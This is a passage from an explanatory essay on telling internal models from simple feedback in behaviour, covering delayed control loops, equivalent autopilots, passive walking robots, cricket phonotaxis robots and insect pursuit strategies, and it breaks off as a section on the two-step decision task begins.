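Here ω is the frequency of the disturbance, τ is the operator's delay and j is the square root of −1. The size of the loop gain is ω_c/ω, which falls as the disturbance gets faster and equals 1 at the crossover frequency ω_c. The loop corrects errors faster when ω_c is higher, but the delay limits how high ω_c can be. The loop becomes unstable if its signals lag by half a cycle or more at the crossover frequency. The 1/(jω) term adds a quarter of a cycle of lag, so the delay must add less than another quarter. With a delay of 0.2 seconds, ω_c must stay below about 7.9 radians a second, or 1.25 cycles a second.

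This also limits the behavioural illusion to slow disturbances. If ω_c is 4 radians a second, the loop gain is about 32 for a disturbance with a period of 50 seconds, 6.4 for a period of 10 seconds and 0.64 for a period of 1 second. Powers kept his disturbances slow, with little variation above 0.2 cycles a second, and his analysis deliberately leaves out fast changes.

The person has to respond differently to each machine to keep the combined behaviour of person and machine the same. Course slides from MIT OpenCourseWare describe what the operator does, apart from the delay, with three kinds of stick. If the stick sets the speed of the thing on the display, the operator responds in proportion to the error. If it sets position, the operator smooths their response. If it sets acceleration, the operator responds to how quickly the error is changing as well as to its size. Someone who responded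 only to the size of the error with an acceleration stick would swing back and forth more and more widely, however gently they moved it.

The operator's behaviour therefore contains information about the machine. Dividing the crossover formula by P gives the operator's part, C, and a researcher who identified C could work out which kind of stick the operator had practised with. C is thus an internal model in the implicit sense, like the learned lead for the moving dot.

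### Two autopilots that give the same orders

Even if researchers overcame all these problems and identified a linear controller perfectly, they would know what command it gives for every history of inputs, but not how it computes that command.

The boat's autopilot shows why. It orders a sideways speed of u = −0.2x − z, where x is the distance from the line and z grows at a rate of 0.01x. Now consider an autopilot with an explicit estimate c of the current, which orders

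u = −0.1x − c.

It predicts that the boat will move sideways at a speed of u + c, compares this with the speed at which x is actually changing, and corrects its estimate by a tenth of the difference every second:

dc/dt = 0.1 [dx/dt − (u + c)].

Engineers call a component like this an observer. It runs a model of the plant and uses errors in its predictions to improve its estimates. But u + c is just −0.1x, so the correction simplifies to

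dc/dt = 0.1 dx/dt + 0.01x.

If the boat starts on the line with c and z both at zero, c therefore always equals 0.1x + z. Substituting this into the new autopilot's order gives −0.2x − z, the same order as the old one. The two autopilots give the same orders in any current, with weeds on the propeller or a broken position sensor.

The orders also do not show which model the observer uses. Suppose a third autopilot wrongly assumes that the engine is twice as strong as it is. It orders u = −(0.34x + c)/2 and corrects c by 0.06 of the prediction error every second. Apart from rounding in the constants 0.34 and 0.06, it gives the same orders as the original. In a current of half a metre a second, its estimate c settles at one metre a second, and the boat still stays on the line.

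The general result is the Youla–Kučera parametrisation, which Dante Youla and Vladimír Kučera developed in the 1970s. Take any linear plant and any observer-based controller that stabilises it. Every other linear controller that stabilises the same plant is equivalent to

u = −Fx̂ + Q(y − ŷ),

where x̂ is the observer's estimate of the plant's state, F is a fixed set of gains and ŷ is the measurement that the observer predicted. Q is a stable linear filter that acts on the prediction error, and different choices of Q produce the different controllers. Engineers use this form to search for good controllers, because any stable Q they try is guaranteed to keep the plant stable.

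Researchers studying standing can rewrite any stabilising linear controller, including a purely reactive one, as an observer with a model of the body. They can also multiply out an observer-based controller into a single formula with no separate model in it. Both descriptions fit the data equally well, so the data support only the claim that people balance as if they used an internal model. Similar limits apply to what researchers can learn from an AI agent's record of interactions.

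Recording inside the controller can help identify it. Ten seconds after the boat meets a current of half a metre per second, the observer's c has reached 0.32, while the original autopilot's z is 0.13.

The controllers are equivalent only while each stays fixed, so learning offers another way to tell them apart, as in the transfer test for grip. If someone puts on a heavy backpack, a nervous system with an explicit model of the body could immediately adjust its responses to both pushes and moving scenes. But a nervous system without a model could do the same by strengthening all its responses when the body felt heavier.

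## Walking machines without controllers

People need their nervous systems to stand upright, but some two-legged machines, called passive dynamic walkers, can walk down a gentle slope with no motor, sensor or computer. They settle into a steady gait and recover from small disturbances, so steady, self-correcting movement does not prove that a system has an internal model.

McGeer (1990), in *Passive Dynamic Walking*, took the idea from a toy that waddles downhill, rocking sideways to lift each foot. His test machine had curved feet and stiff legs half a metre long. Its two outer legs swung together, alternating with a centre leg, so it couldn't fall sideways. Started by hand at the top of a ramp, it settled within a few steps into a gait that suited the slope. On a 2.5 per cent slope it walked at 0.46 metres a second.

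This machine did contain small motors, which lifted each swinging foot just clear of the ground because a stiff leg would otherwise scuff it (McGeer 1988). Gravity alone drove the walking. McGeer calculated that freely bending knees could lift the feet without motors, and later walkers had such knees. Collins, Wisse and Ruina (2001) built one with two legs, knees and arms. It stood 85 centimetres tall and walked down a 3.1-degree slope at about half a metre a second, powered by 1.3 watts from gravity.

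### How a rimless wheel corrects its speed

McGeer used a rimless wagon wheel to explain the energy of walking. The wheel rolls downhill by pivoting over one spoke until the next one hits the ground. In *Underactuated Robotics*, Tedrake (2024) works through the mechanics for a wheel with all its mass at the hub. The spokes have length l, adjacent spokes are separated by an angle 2a, the slope is s, and w is the wheel's angular speed just after an impact.

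While the wheel pivots over a spoke, its hub drops by 2l sin a sin s and gains speed. Just before the next impact, the square of the angular speed is

w² + 4(g/l) sin a sin s.

The hub is then moving at right angles to the old spoke. The impact removes the part of that motion that points along the new spoke, which multiplies the angular speed by cos 2a. So

(next w)² = cos² 2a × [w² + 4(g/l) sin a sin s].

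The speed repeats from step to step when the impact removes exactly what the slope adds. This happens at a speed w₀, where

w₀² = 4(g/l) sin a sin s cot² 2a.

Subtracting one equation from the other shows what happens to a wheel that is going too fast or too slowly:

(next w)² − w₀² = cos² 2a × (w² − w₀²).

The slope adds the same amount of energy on every step, but the impact removes a fixed fraction of the wheel's energy. The wheel therefore loses energy overall when it rolls faster than its steady speed and gains energy when it rolls slower. With 12 spokes, a is 15 degrees and the deviation of w² from its steady value shrinks by a factor of 0.75 per step. If the spokes are a metre long and the slope is 3 degrees, the steady speed is 1.26 radians a second. A shove that makes the wheel 20 per cent too fast leaves it 5 per cent too fast after five steps and about 1 per cent too fast after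 ten.

Someone who saw only these speeds could describe them perfectly with a controller that measures w² at each step and corrects a quarter of the error. The wheel's behaviour under other conditions would count against that description. On a slope of 4 degrees the wheel settles at 1.46 radians a second, whereas a controller with a target speed and an integrator, like the boat's autopilot, would return to 1.26. With 18 spokes instead of 12, each step removes about 12% of the error instead of a quarter, because the rate of recovery depends only on the angle between the spokes.

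The steady speed also carries information about the slope, since w₀² is proportional to sin s, but this relationship is too trivial to count as an implicit model.

The wheel's self-correction has limits. If a knock leaves it turning at less than 0.65 radians a second after an impact, about half its steady speed, the hub can't get over the next spoke and the wheel rocks to a standstill. On slopes below about 1.1 degrees, this wheel has no steady rolling speed at all.

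McGeer's two-legged machine was more delicate. An error in its speed shrank to 70 per cent of its size with each step. A mismatch between speed and step length reversed direction at every step and shrank more slowly, to 83 per cent of its size each time. Many of the designs he analysed could tolerate only a few per cent of error in the starting speed of the supporting leg. A typical walker could survive a knock at the hip about a quarter as strong as the one needed to topple the same machine standing with its legs locked. A little friction in the hip joint could stop it from walking, and moving the legs' centres of mass by a few millimetres made a noticeable difference.

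McGeer also found that how quickly a walker recovered from small disturbances was a poor predictor of whether it would survive large ones. Some machines with weaker step-to-step stability could withstand a larger disturbance in mid-stride. An experimenter who tried only gentle pushes could therefore misjudge how robust a walker was.

### Adding power and learning

Passive walkers need a slope only as a source of energy. *Efficient bipedal robots based on passive-dynamic walkers* (Collins, Ruina and colleagues, 2005) described three robots that walked on level ground, powered by small motors or air-driven muscles instead of gravity. The Cornell robot pushed off with its ankles, and the Delft robot swung its legs from the hip. Both sensed little more than foot contact, and their motors or valves received simple on-off commands. The Cornell robot's control program was 68 lines long and the Delft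 robot's about 30.

The usual measure of efficiency is the cost of transport, which is the energy a walker uses divided by its weight times the distance it travels. One version counts all the energy, and the other counts only the mechanical work of the motors or muscles. Collins and colleagues compared their robots with people and with ASIMO, Honda's humanoid robot, which controlled the angle of every joint throughout each step. They estimated the figures for ASIMO.

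| Walker | Cost counting all energy | Cost counting mechanical work |
|---|---|---|
| Person | 0.2 | 0.05 |
| Cornell robot | 0.2 | 0.055 |
| Delft robot | 5.3 | 0.08 |
| MIT robot | 10.5 | at least 0.02 |
| ASIMO | 3.2 | 1.6 |

All three robots needed far less mechanical work than ASIMO, but only the Cornell robot used less energy overall. The Delft robot wasted most of its energy reducing the pressure of its gas supply, and the MIT robot was light and slow but carried a computer that used a lot of power. The Cornell robot's efficiency came with limitations. It could only walk forwards, it fell on uneven ground, and even when well tuned it walked successfully on about 30 per cent of attempts.

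Collins and colleagues suggest that steady human walking might need only simple control too. The robots show that this is possible, but not that people walk this way. McGeer's measurements of his own legs provide some evidence against a fully passive account. When he stood on a ledge and let one leg dangle, it took about 1.4 seconds to swing forward and back. A step in his simplest two-legged model takes about 65 per cent of that time, or 0.9 seconds. His actual steps took 0.50 to 0.55 seconds, so his muscles must have been speeding up the swing. Tedrake describes recordings in which the muscles of the swinging leg are almost inactive except at the start and end of the swing. A short burst of activity at each end could speed up a swing that is otherwise mostly passive.

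The MIT robot in *Learning to Walk in 20 Minutes*, by Tedrake, Zhang and Seung, learned its control policy. Before learning, the 44-centimetre robot could walk down a small ramp while its ankle motors held still, but on level ground it waddled to a halt. The policy took two inputs, the body's sideways tilt and how fast the tilt was changing, and set the angle of the ankles. On every step the robot made small random changes to the policy's 35 adjustable numbers. The learning program then moved the numbers in the direction of those changes if the step came closer to the target gait than expected, and in the opposite direction if the step was worse than expected.

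Within a minute, the robot was lifting its feet on nearly every step, and within 20 minutes, or about 960 steps, it had a reliable gait. The slowest-fading part of a disturbance kept 74 per cent of its size from one step to the next, compared with 78 and 80 per cent under the researchers' two hand-designed controllers and 88 per cent for the passive version on a ramp.

The learning program estimated the future errors to expect from each step, but it never predicted how the robot would move, and the policy didn't use the estimate to set the ankles. The robot was therefore model-free, even though it adjusted to tiles and carpet as it walked. An observer could easily mistake that adjustment for evidence of a model of the floor. Tedrake and colleagues also made the learning easier by taking the target gait from the passive walker. They chose the two inputs because their own hand-designed controllers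 had used them. The policy had little left to learn because the legs already produced most of the walking motion.

### Does the body compute?

Some researchers say a body like this performs "morphological computation", meaning that its shape and materials carry out processing that a brain or computer would otherwise have to do. Reynaga and Azizi list the term among eight earlier names for what they call mechanical control.

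In 2013 Keyan Zahedi and Nihat Ay proposed ways to measure morphological computation. One of them is the conditional mutual information

I(W′; W | A),

where W is the present state of the body and its surroundings, W′ is the next state and A is the controller's action. It measures how much the present state reveals about the next one to someone who already knows the action. A lamp with separate "on" and "off" buttons, one of which someone presses at every step, scores zero, because the button alone settles what the lamp does next. In 2016 Zahedi, by then publishing as Ghazi-Zahedi, and colleagues applied measures of this kind to simulated hopping. They found more morphological computation with muscles than with an electric motor, and the amount varied over the course of a hop.

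The measure can overstate the body's contribution. Suppose a lamp's cord switches it on if it is off and off if it is on. If the lamp is on half the time, and people pull the cord without regard to whether it is on, the lamp scores one bit, the highest possible value for something with two states. Yet predicting its next state depends as much on knowing whether the cord is pulled as on knowing whether the lamp is already on. A boulder rolling down a hill can also score highly, because its present position and speed largely determine where it goes next. The measure shows how much of what happens depends on the present physical state, but not whether that dependence is useful or amounts to computation.

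Vincent Müller and Matej Hoffmann argued in 2017 that a body's contribution to behaviour rarely amounts to computation. They distinguished bodies that make control easier, such as passive walkers, from bodies that make perception easier, and counted neither as computing. They reserved "morphological computation" for rare cases such as reservoir computing, in which engineers feed signals into a physical system, such as a soft body, and read the results of a calculation from its movements. This agrees with Miłkowski's view that a good body can make a computation unnecessary. The rimless wheel supports both views. An engineer can use an equation to calculate the wheel's next speed, but the wheel's speed is corrected by its impact with the ground. Saying that the wheel computes this correction invites a search for an internal model that doesn't exist.

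### Disturbing the body

On smooth ground, a passive walker and a robot that forces its joints along the same path would look identical, but disturbing them can reveal the difference. The passive walker returns to its gait over several steps at a rate that depends on its shape, while the robot's recovery also depends on how strongly its motors respond to errors. In animals, researchers can also compare how quickly the animal recovers with how fast its nerves carry signals, and check whether the commands to its muscles change.

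A dead fish is the clearest case, since it sends no commands. Beal, Hover and colleagues (2006), in *Passive propulsion in vortex wakes*, placed a dead trout in flowing water behind a cylinder, which shed a trail of vortices. The body flexed in time with the vortices and extracted enough energy from them to move upstream. It was too far from the cylinder for suction to have pulled it. This shows that swimming movements in such a wake need no control. Living trout might still make some effort there, but recordings from live trout behind a cylinder show very little muscle activity, most of it towards the head.

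Running cockroaches take steps as short as 50 milliseconds. To disturb one within a single step, Devin Jindrich built a tiny cannon from a plastic pen and mounted it on the insect's back, as *Cockroaches Take it in Their Stride* recounts. Firing it sideways jolted the cockroach for 10 milliseconds. Jindrich and Full (2002), in *Dynamic stabilization of rapid hexapedal locomotion*, report that the insects began to recover before their next step, and that their bodies responded sideways like a damped spring. They concluded only that the speed of recovery supports the possibility that mechanics supplement reflexes. Reynaga and Azizi put the delays of sensing and responding at 10 to 500 milliseconds across animals and senses, so the fastest reflexes might also have contributed.

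Muscle recordings provide a second line of evidence. Georgia Tech's *How roaches run on rough terrain* (2015) reports that researchers ran cockroaches over obstacles up to three times their hip height and detected no change in the activation of important control muscles. The activation did change with still larger obstacles. Insects' nervous circuits, some of which engineers have copied in robots, evidently play a larger part on rough enough ground.

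In *Running over rough terrain* (2006), Monica Daley and colleagues hid a drop in the path of running guinea fowl so that the birds couldn't prepare for it. They stumbled only once in 19 runs and never fell, according to figures that Improbable Research's *The effect of potholes in the path of helmeted guinea fowl* (2014) quotes from the paper. When the birds could see the drop, they stumbled in 4 of 20 runs, falling twice, and stopped in another 6. Daley's *Understanding the Agility of Running Birds* (2018) suggests that they may be cautious about unfamiliar ground to avoid injury. After plenty of practice with a visible drop, they ran over it at full speed, much as they did when it was hidden.

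Daley explains how a bird can cope with a hole it hasn't noticed. Just before landing, the leg swings backwards on a regular schedule. If the ground is lower than usual, the foot lands later, when the leg has swung further, and the new angle limits the change in load. The calf muscle also responds directly. In a hidden hole 8 centimetres deep, its peak force fell by 81 per cent compared with ordinary strides, while its electrical activity stayed the same, so the change in force came from the mechanics of the muscle and leg rather than a new command.

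But Daley finds the phrase "passive dynamics" misleading for animals, because the nervous system sets the muscles' activity beforehand and so influences how the leg will react. An internal model could help choose that activity, but so could trial and error like the MIT robot's. If the bird's commands don't change during a stumble, it isn't correcting them at that moment, but this doesn't show how it came to have such suitable commands.

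Recovery alone is even weaker evidence that mechanics keep a walker stable. *Sensorimotor delays constrain robust locomotion in a 3D kinematic model* (2025) describes a simulated fly that has no springy limbs or other mechanical aids and overcomes disturbances using only feedback from sensors in its legs. Seeing a real fly recover from a push therefore wouldn't show whether nerves or mechanics had kept it upright. People seem to use both when walking. Jindrich and Full note that passive mechanics help steady a walking person from front to back, but that people keep from falling sideways by choosing where to put each foot.

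One way to separate the contributions is to remove a reflex and disturb the animal again. *Tuning of feedforward control enables stable muscle force-length dynamics* reports such a test in guinea fowl whose calf-muscle nerve had regrown after an injury, which restores the commands to the muscle but not its own stretch reflex. When these birds ran over obstacles, the muscle adjusted its work much as it did in other birds, so that adjustment doesn't depend on the reflex. They were worse at adjusting how long the muscle stayed active, which suggests that the reflex normally helps with this.

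During steady running, the muscle also became active 23 milliseconds earlier in these birds than in birds with the reflex intact. The researchers interpret this as the nervous system retuning its advance commands to make up for the lost feedback. The earlier timing suggests an implicit model of the leg, but a forward model isn't needed to explain it. A rule that adjusted the timing a little after each poor step, like the lead rule for the moving dot, could produce the same 23-millisecond shift.

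## Crickets, dragonflies and the robots built to copy them

A cricket following a distant song needs some controller to turn sound into steering, unlike a passive walker, which walks through the mechanics of its legs and the ground alone. Biologists can use robots to find out how simple the cricket's controller could be. They build the smallest circuit that might work, put it in a robot, play the sounds that the animal hears, and record where the robot goes.

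Barbara Webb began using this method in the 1990s to study how female crickets find males. A female walks towards a singing male of her own species, mostly ignores the songs of other species, and goes to one male when several are singing. She therefore seems to recognise the song, choose a singer and work out where he is. Webb's robots had neither a stored template of the right song nor a procedure for choosing a singer, although an engineer might have included both by writing a separate program for each job.

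### An ear that works best at one pitch

A cricket's ears are on its front legs, and an air-filled tube connects them. Sound reaches the outside of each eardrum directly and the inside slightly later, through the tube from the other side of the body. The eardrum vibrates according to the difference between the two sounds.

In 1997 Henrik Lund, Webb and John Hallam copied this arrangement with two microphones and an electronic delay. The song has a pitch of about 4.7 kilohertz, so a quarter of a cycle lasts 53 microseconds, the time sound takes to travel the 18 millimetres between the microphones. The circuit delayed each microphone's signal by a quarter of a cycle and subtracted it from the other's undelayed signal.

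Suppose the sound comes from directly to the right. It reaches the left microphone a quarter of a cycle late, and the delay adds another quarter, so the signal that the right ear subtracts is upside down. Subtracting an upside-down copy doubles the right ear's signal. In the left ear, the two signals are both a quarter of a cycle late, so they cancel. For a sound at an angle θ to the right of straight ahead, the strengths are

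right = 2 sin[45° × (1 + sin θ)]

left = 2 sin[45° × (1 − sin θ)].

For a song coming from 30° to the right, the two strengths are 1.85 and 0.77. If the song is an octave higher, the 45° in both formulas becomes 90°. The two strengths are then equal whatever the direction, so the robot can't tell left from right. Real crickets are also poor at approaching songs of the wrong pitch, and the tuning of their hearing cells explains only part of this. The geometry of the ear may explain the rest.

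### Recognition and choice without a template

The difference in strength then becomes a difference in timing, because a stronger input brings a neuron to its firing threshold sooner. For example, a neuron that fires when its summed input reaches 20 units will fire after about 11 milliseconds if it receives 1.85 units per millisecond, and after about 26 milliseconds if it receives 0.77.

In 2000, Webb and Tom Scutt described a robot controller with four neurons. Two were modelled on a pair of neurons that carry sound signals to a cricket's brain, and the other two turned the robot left or right. The side that responded first set the direction of the turn. The robot repeated this as the song continued, zigzagging to the loudspeaker.

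The robot also seemed to recognise the song's rhythm. Cricket songs consist of short syllables with gaps between them, and the neurons responded mainly to the start of each syllable. If the neurons needed 15 milliseconds of quiet to recover, for example, a song with 20-millisecond gaps would trigger a new response at every syllable. With 10-millisecond gaps, they would respond only to the first syllable, and the robot would get too few corrections to follow the song. It also gets too few if the syllables come very slowly.

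When two speakers played the same song, the robot usually went to one of them instead of between them. A small difference in loudness or timing determined which speaker it turned toward first. As the robot moved closer to that speaker, the song from it became louder.

The first of these robots was made of Lego. According to the University of Edinburgh's *Phonotaxis in crickets and robots*, its successor could respond to real cricket songs, so the researchers could repeat experiments that biologists had done on crickets. Webb's *View From the Boundary* (2001) uses the cricket robot to argue that the terms "representation" and "information processing" can be misleading in explanations of how animals perceive. The robot never compares what it hears with a stored pattern, but it has an implicit model of the song, because someone who measured its microphone spacing and its neurons' recovery time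 could work out the song's pitch and rhythm.

### What a working robot proves

Webb and Reeve, in *Robot models of cricket auditory behaviour*, quote Lord Kelvin, who said that he understood a subject only if he could build a mechanical model of it. But a robot that reproduces a behaviour without a song template shows only that the behaviour doesn't require one, at least for the songs and conditions that the researchers tried. It doesn't show that crickets lack a template or use the robot's circuit.

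The robot needed only one process to recognise a song and steer towards it, but later work suggests that crickets use two. In 2005 James Poulet and Berthold Hedwig found that females walking on a trackball turn quickly towards individual sound pulses. While an attractive song is playing, they even turn towards pulses that would not attract them if played alone. Recognising the song therefore seems to switch on a separate steering response. In 2015 Stefan Schöneich, Konstantinos Kostarakos and Hedwig described a small circuit in the cricket brain that is selective for the interval between pulses.

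*Can robots make good models of biological behaviour?* (Webb, 2001) defends using robots to represent hypotheses about particular animals. It lists seven ways such models can differ, including how relevant they are to biology and whether their basic units are, say, neurons or whole behaviours. One objection, *Can robots without Hebbian plasticity make good models of adaptive behaviour?* (2001), answers no and argues that every variable and mechanism in a model must have a real counterpart. Other critics doubted that robots had yet taught biologists much. *Some virtues of modeling with both hands* shares Webb's preference for modelling real animals over invented ones, and compares judging a model by its behaviour alone to working with one hand tied behind one's back.

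Requiring every variable in the model to have a counterpart in the animal is reasonable if the aim is to explain how a cricket works. It is too strict for testing whether a mechanism is sufficient for a task, since a robot with wheels and four neurons can show that the task does not require a template. To support the claim that crickets use a certain circuit, researchers also need recordings from crickets.

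### What would count as a forward model in an insect

A cricket robot doesn't need to predict anything, but other insect behaviour seems to require prediction. Many insects have a reflex that keeps them on course by turning them right when the scene swings to the right. When an insect deliberately turns left, the scene also swings to the right across its eyes, so the reflex should turn it back. Campbell, Lin and Krapp (2025), in *A control engineering perspective on the advantages of efference copies*, describe a proposal that insects have two layers of control, with an inner loop for stabilising reflexes. An efference copy, a copy of the command sent to the muscles, could keep the two layers from working against each other.

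The copy could do this through a forward model that predicts how the scene will move, or it could switch off the reflex during the turn, as locusts seem to do when they swerve to escape. Webb (2004), in *Neural mechanisms for prediction*, proposes three criteria for deciding whether an insect is predicting. The nervous system should enhance or suppress specific, relevant sensations. The effect should match the expected sensation in size and timing. It should also adapt if the link between movement and sensation changes.

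A male cricket's song would deafen him to his rivals if his hearing neurons responded to it fully. While he sings, a signal from his motor system inhibits one of these neurons at the moments when his own sound would excite it. The sound can't be causing the inhibition, because it continues when researchers remove a wing to make his singing movements silent. But its strength doesn't vary with the size of his wing movements. The cricket therefore meets Webb's first criterion and the timing part of the second, but the mechanism is closer to a well-timed switch than to a full forward model.

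Some behaviour that looks like prediction has a partly mechanical cause. When a cockroach flies, one set of its nerve cells becomes less sensitive to wind. Webb reports that this seems to happen partly because the insect's rear sensory organs are held in a position that pinches the nerve.

### Dragonflies and the direction of the head

A dragonfly catches about 95 per cent of the insects it chases, often in less than half a second. Many researchers thought it did this with a feedback rule that kept the prey at a constant angle. In *Internal models direct dragonfly interception steering* (2015), Matteo Mischiati, Anthony Leonardo and colleagues argued that dragonflies also use models of their own bodies and of their prey's motion. They put reflective markers on the dragonflies and filmed them chasing fruit flies or a bead on a pulley, so that they could track the orientation of the head and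 body as well as the flight path.

The dragonflies made large turns even when the prey flew straight. The University of Maryland's *Alumnus Matteo Mischiati is lead author of sensorimotor control study in Nature* reports that most of their manoeuvres didn't coincide with a change in the prey's motion. This rules out the idea that a dragonfly turns only when its prey does, but it is weak evidence against feedback in general. A dragonfly following a constant-angle rule has to turn whenever the angle starts to drift, which often happens even when the prey flies straight. Lin and Leonardo (2017), in *Heuristic Rules Underlying Dragonfly Prey Selection And Interception*, describe the dragonfly as trying to keep the prey directly overhead, its body in line with the prey's flight, and its head pointing at the prey. Correcting errors in all three would produce many turns, whatever the prey did.

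The head movements are better evidence. In *Active head control and its role in steering during dragonfly interception flights*, Mischiati, Lin and colleagues point out that the prey's image can drift across the dragonfly's eye when either the dragonfly turns or the prey moves. Whenever the dragonfly's body rotated, its head turned the other way and kept the prey in the sharpest part of its vision. The head lagged the body by only about 4 milliseconds, while the dragonfly took about 50 to react when the prey turned. Earlier measurements had put the head's response to a drifting image at about 25 milliseconds, so the dragonfly can't have been waiting to see the drift.

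These movements fit Webb's first two criteria, since they are specific and match the expected disturbance in size and timing. They don't show that the dragonfly uses a forward model, because a single command could turn the body and head in opposite directions without predicting where the image would go. A fast reflex triggered by the neck twisting might also contribute, as Webb notes that some insect reflexes take only about a millisecond. To test the third criterion, an experimenter could add a small weight to the dragonfly's body and see whether the head movements adapted to its slower turns.

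The flight path is less informative about prediction. *Flight of the dragonflies and damselflies* reports that dragonfly paths fit several guidance strategies equally well, including a feedback law that engineers use to guide missiles.

### Two small flies and proportional navigation

The missile law is called proportional navigation. Let λ be the direction of the line from the pursuer to its target, measured against a fixed direction such as north, and let γ be the direction in which the pursuer is travelling. Then

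dγ/dt at time t = N × dλ/dt at time t − τ,

where N is a constant and τ is the pursuer's delay. If the line to the target turns by 10 degrees a second and N is 3, the pursuer turns by 30 degrees a second. The rule is a way of reaching the constant bearing that people may use when they run to catch a ball, and it needs no estimate of the target's size, speed or distance.

N determines how well the rule steadies the line. The line's turning rate varies as the distance raised to the power N − 2 if the target flies straight, the pursuer responds without delay, and the gap closes at about the pursuer's speed. With N = 3, halving the distance halves the turning rate. With N = 1.5, halving the distance raises the turning rate by about 40 per cent, so the pursuer has to turn more and more sharply as it closes in.

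Fabian, Sumner and colleagues (2018), in *Interception by two predatory fly species is explained by a proportional navigation*, tested the rule on a robber fly 6 millimetres long and a killer fly 4 millimetres long. They filmed the flies chasing beads on a line, using 1,000 frames a second, and reconstructed the flights in three dimensions. To test erratic targets as well, they dangled a bead from a stick in front of the robber flies and released live fruit flies near the killer flies.

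The researchers compared proportional navigation with two other feedback rules. In pure pursuit, the fly turns towards the target at a rate proportional to the angle between its heading and the target. In deviated pursuit, it tries to keep that angle at a fixed value other than zero. The table gives the share of the variation in the flies' turning that each rule explained, where 1 is a perfect fit.

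| Fly and target | Flights | Pure pursuit | Deviated pursuit | Proportional navigation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robber fly, steady bead | 109 | 0.04 | 0.14 | 0.23 |
| Robber fly, erratic bead | 17 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.59 |
| Killer fly, steady bead | 59 | 0.02 | 0.48 | 0.65 |
| Killer fly, live fruit fly | 8 | 0.04 | 0.54 | 0.57 |

Erratic targets were especially informative for the robber fly because, when the bead moved steadily, the line from the fly to the bead turned so slowly that small tracking errors could hide the fly's response. For the killer fly, the narrow gap in fit between proportional navigation and deviated pursuit is weak evidence by itself. Deviated pursuit amounts to proportional navigation with N fixed at 1, so a rule with an adjustable N will always fit at least as well. Deviated pursuit also requires the fly to turn in proportion to its error from a fixed angle, and Fabian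 and colleagues looked for such turns and found none.

The best values were an N of about 3 and a delay of 28 milliseconds for the robber fly, and an N of about 1.5 and a delay of 18 milliseconds for the killer fly. Simulated flies using the rule took courses within 7 to 10 degrees of the real ones on average. The killer fly attacks from much closer than the robber fly, so when the bead moved steadily, the line to its target turned about ten times as fast. A simulated killer fly with the robber fly's settings overcorrected and took a longer route.

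The analysis included only successful chases, and left out the take-off and the last centimetre. It also didn't include a controller that predicts the prey's path, so it shows that these flies don't need one, without showing that they lack one. A predictive controller could be hard to tell apart from the rule. Suppose the fly assumes that its prey will keep flying straight, and predicts how far it will miss by if it doesn't turn. If the line to the prey is turning at a rate w (in radians a second), the gap is closing at speed V and t seconds remain, then

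predicted miss = Vwt².

The sideways acceleration that removes this miss with the least steering effort is 3 × miss / t², or 3Vw. A fly moving at speed V accelerates sideways at V times its turning rate, so it should turn at 3w. This is proportional navigation with N = 3, the value that Fabian and colleagues found for the robber fly and identified as optimal for a target that doesn't manoeuvre. The fly could have evolved this rule without being able to calculate a miss.

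### Why the two studies don't conflict

The best evidence for prediction in dragonflies comes from the direction of their heads, which Mischiati's team measured. Fabian's team could measure only flight paths, because their flies were too small to track head and body separately. They accept that the flies might also use internal models to keep their eyes on the prey, and then feed the turning of their gaze into the steering rule.

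In *Dragonfly-Inspired Algorithms for Intercept Trajectory Planning*, Chance simulates a dragonfly that combines feedback with an internal model. It steers to keep the prey's image at a chosen point on its eye. When it also uses information about its own manoeuvres to move that point, its path becomes equivalent to one produced by proportional navigation, a feedback rule. A predator could therefore have an internal model of its own movements and still appear to follow a feedback rule.

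Fabian and colleagues also give a reason to be careful with evidence that dragonflies don't use proportional navigation. *Strategies of dragonfly interception* (Chance, 2019) cites the 2015 study's finding that dragonflies hold the line to their prey steady only briefly before capture. But proportional navigation with a low N describes killer flies' turns well, even though they hold the line less steady than robber flies do.

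Varennes, Krapp and Viollet (2020), in *Two pursuit strategies for a single sensorimotor control task in blowfly*, found that the rule contributed almost nothing to how male blowflies chased a moving dummy. The males flew straight at the dummy in the horizontal plane but kept it about 23 degrees from their heading in the vertical plane.

### Newer evidence of prediction

In Dauzere-Peres and Wystrach (2024), in *Ants integrate proprioception as well as visual context and efference copies*, desert ants walked on a trackball while a computer rotated the scene around them. In the dark, the ants swung regularly between left and right turns. The researchers varied the gain g, which sets how far the scene moves for a given turn. If an ant turns at a rate ω, the scene moves past it at gω. An ant that expects the natural amount of motion, ω, therefore experiences a prediction error of

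gω − ω = (g − 1)ω.

At a gain of 1, the error is zero. At a gain of −1, the scene moved the wrong way, and ants often got stuck turning in one direction. At a gain of 0, the scene stayed still relative to the ant, and ants got stuck about as often as at −1. If they responded only to the motion they saw, they should have behaved as they did in the dark, where they also saw no motion. Ants that turned faster also got stuck more often at a gain of 0, as they should if they expected more motion, but this relationship disappeared in the dark. *Predictive coding and oscillations underlie the optomotor response in distant insect lineages*, by Dauzere-Peres, de Wever and Wystrach, reports similar responses to prediction errors in earwigs.

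This is good evidence that ants compare what they see with an expectation that depends on how fast they turn. But the expectation may not come from the motor command, because an ant could sense the turn through its legs. To separate the two sources, Dauzere-Peres and Wystrach used two balls, one nearly twice as heavy as the other. The ants turned slightly faster on the lighter ball but sent stronger commands on the heavier one. An expectation based on sensed movement should therefore be larger on the lighter ball, while one based only on commands should be larger, or at least no smaller, on the heavier ball. They concluded that ants use both sources and the look of the scene. Only the part that comes from commands would be a forward model, since comparing sensed movement with seen movement requires no prediction.

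Fruit flies provide clearer evidence of a signal from the motor system. Dallmann et al. (2025) traced nerve pathways that suppress signals from movement sensors in the legs. AZoLifeSciences' *Understanding Proprioception and Motor Control in Fruit Flies* (2025) reports that the suppression occurred when flies moved their own legs but not when something else moved them, and that it may begin before the leg moves. An on/off switch would be enough to produce this pattern. Dauzere-Peres and Wystrach cite recordings in which inhibition of a fruit fly's motion-sensitive visual cells increases in proportion to how much the fly turns, which comes closer to Webb's second criterion.

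*Sensorimotor delays constrain robust locomotion in a 3D kinematic model* suggests that flies also predict where their joints will be. Its simulated fly, which has no springy limbs, stopped walking when its controller predicted less far ahead than the motor delay. But the researchers had designed that controller around prediction, so a different controller might be able to walk without predicting.

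## The two-step task and learners that only look model-based

Experiments on catching, gripping and balancing mostly test predictions about bodies and moving objects over a few seconds at most. Psychologists who study decisions ask whether people's choices between options are model-based or model-free. The model-free method is to prefer whichever option has led to reward before. In most laboratory tasks, the two methods lead to the same choices. Daw, Gershman and colleagues (2011), in *Model-based influences on humans' choices and striatal prediction errors*, used a two-step task to tell them apart.

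### A win by the rare route

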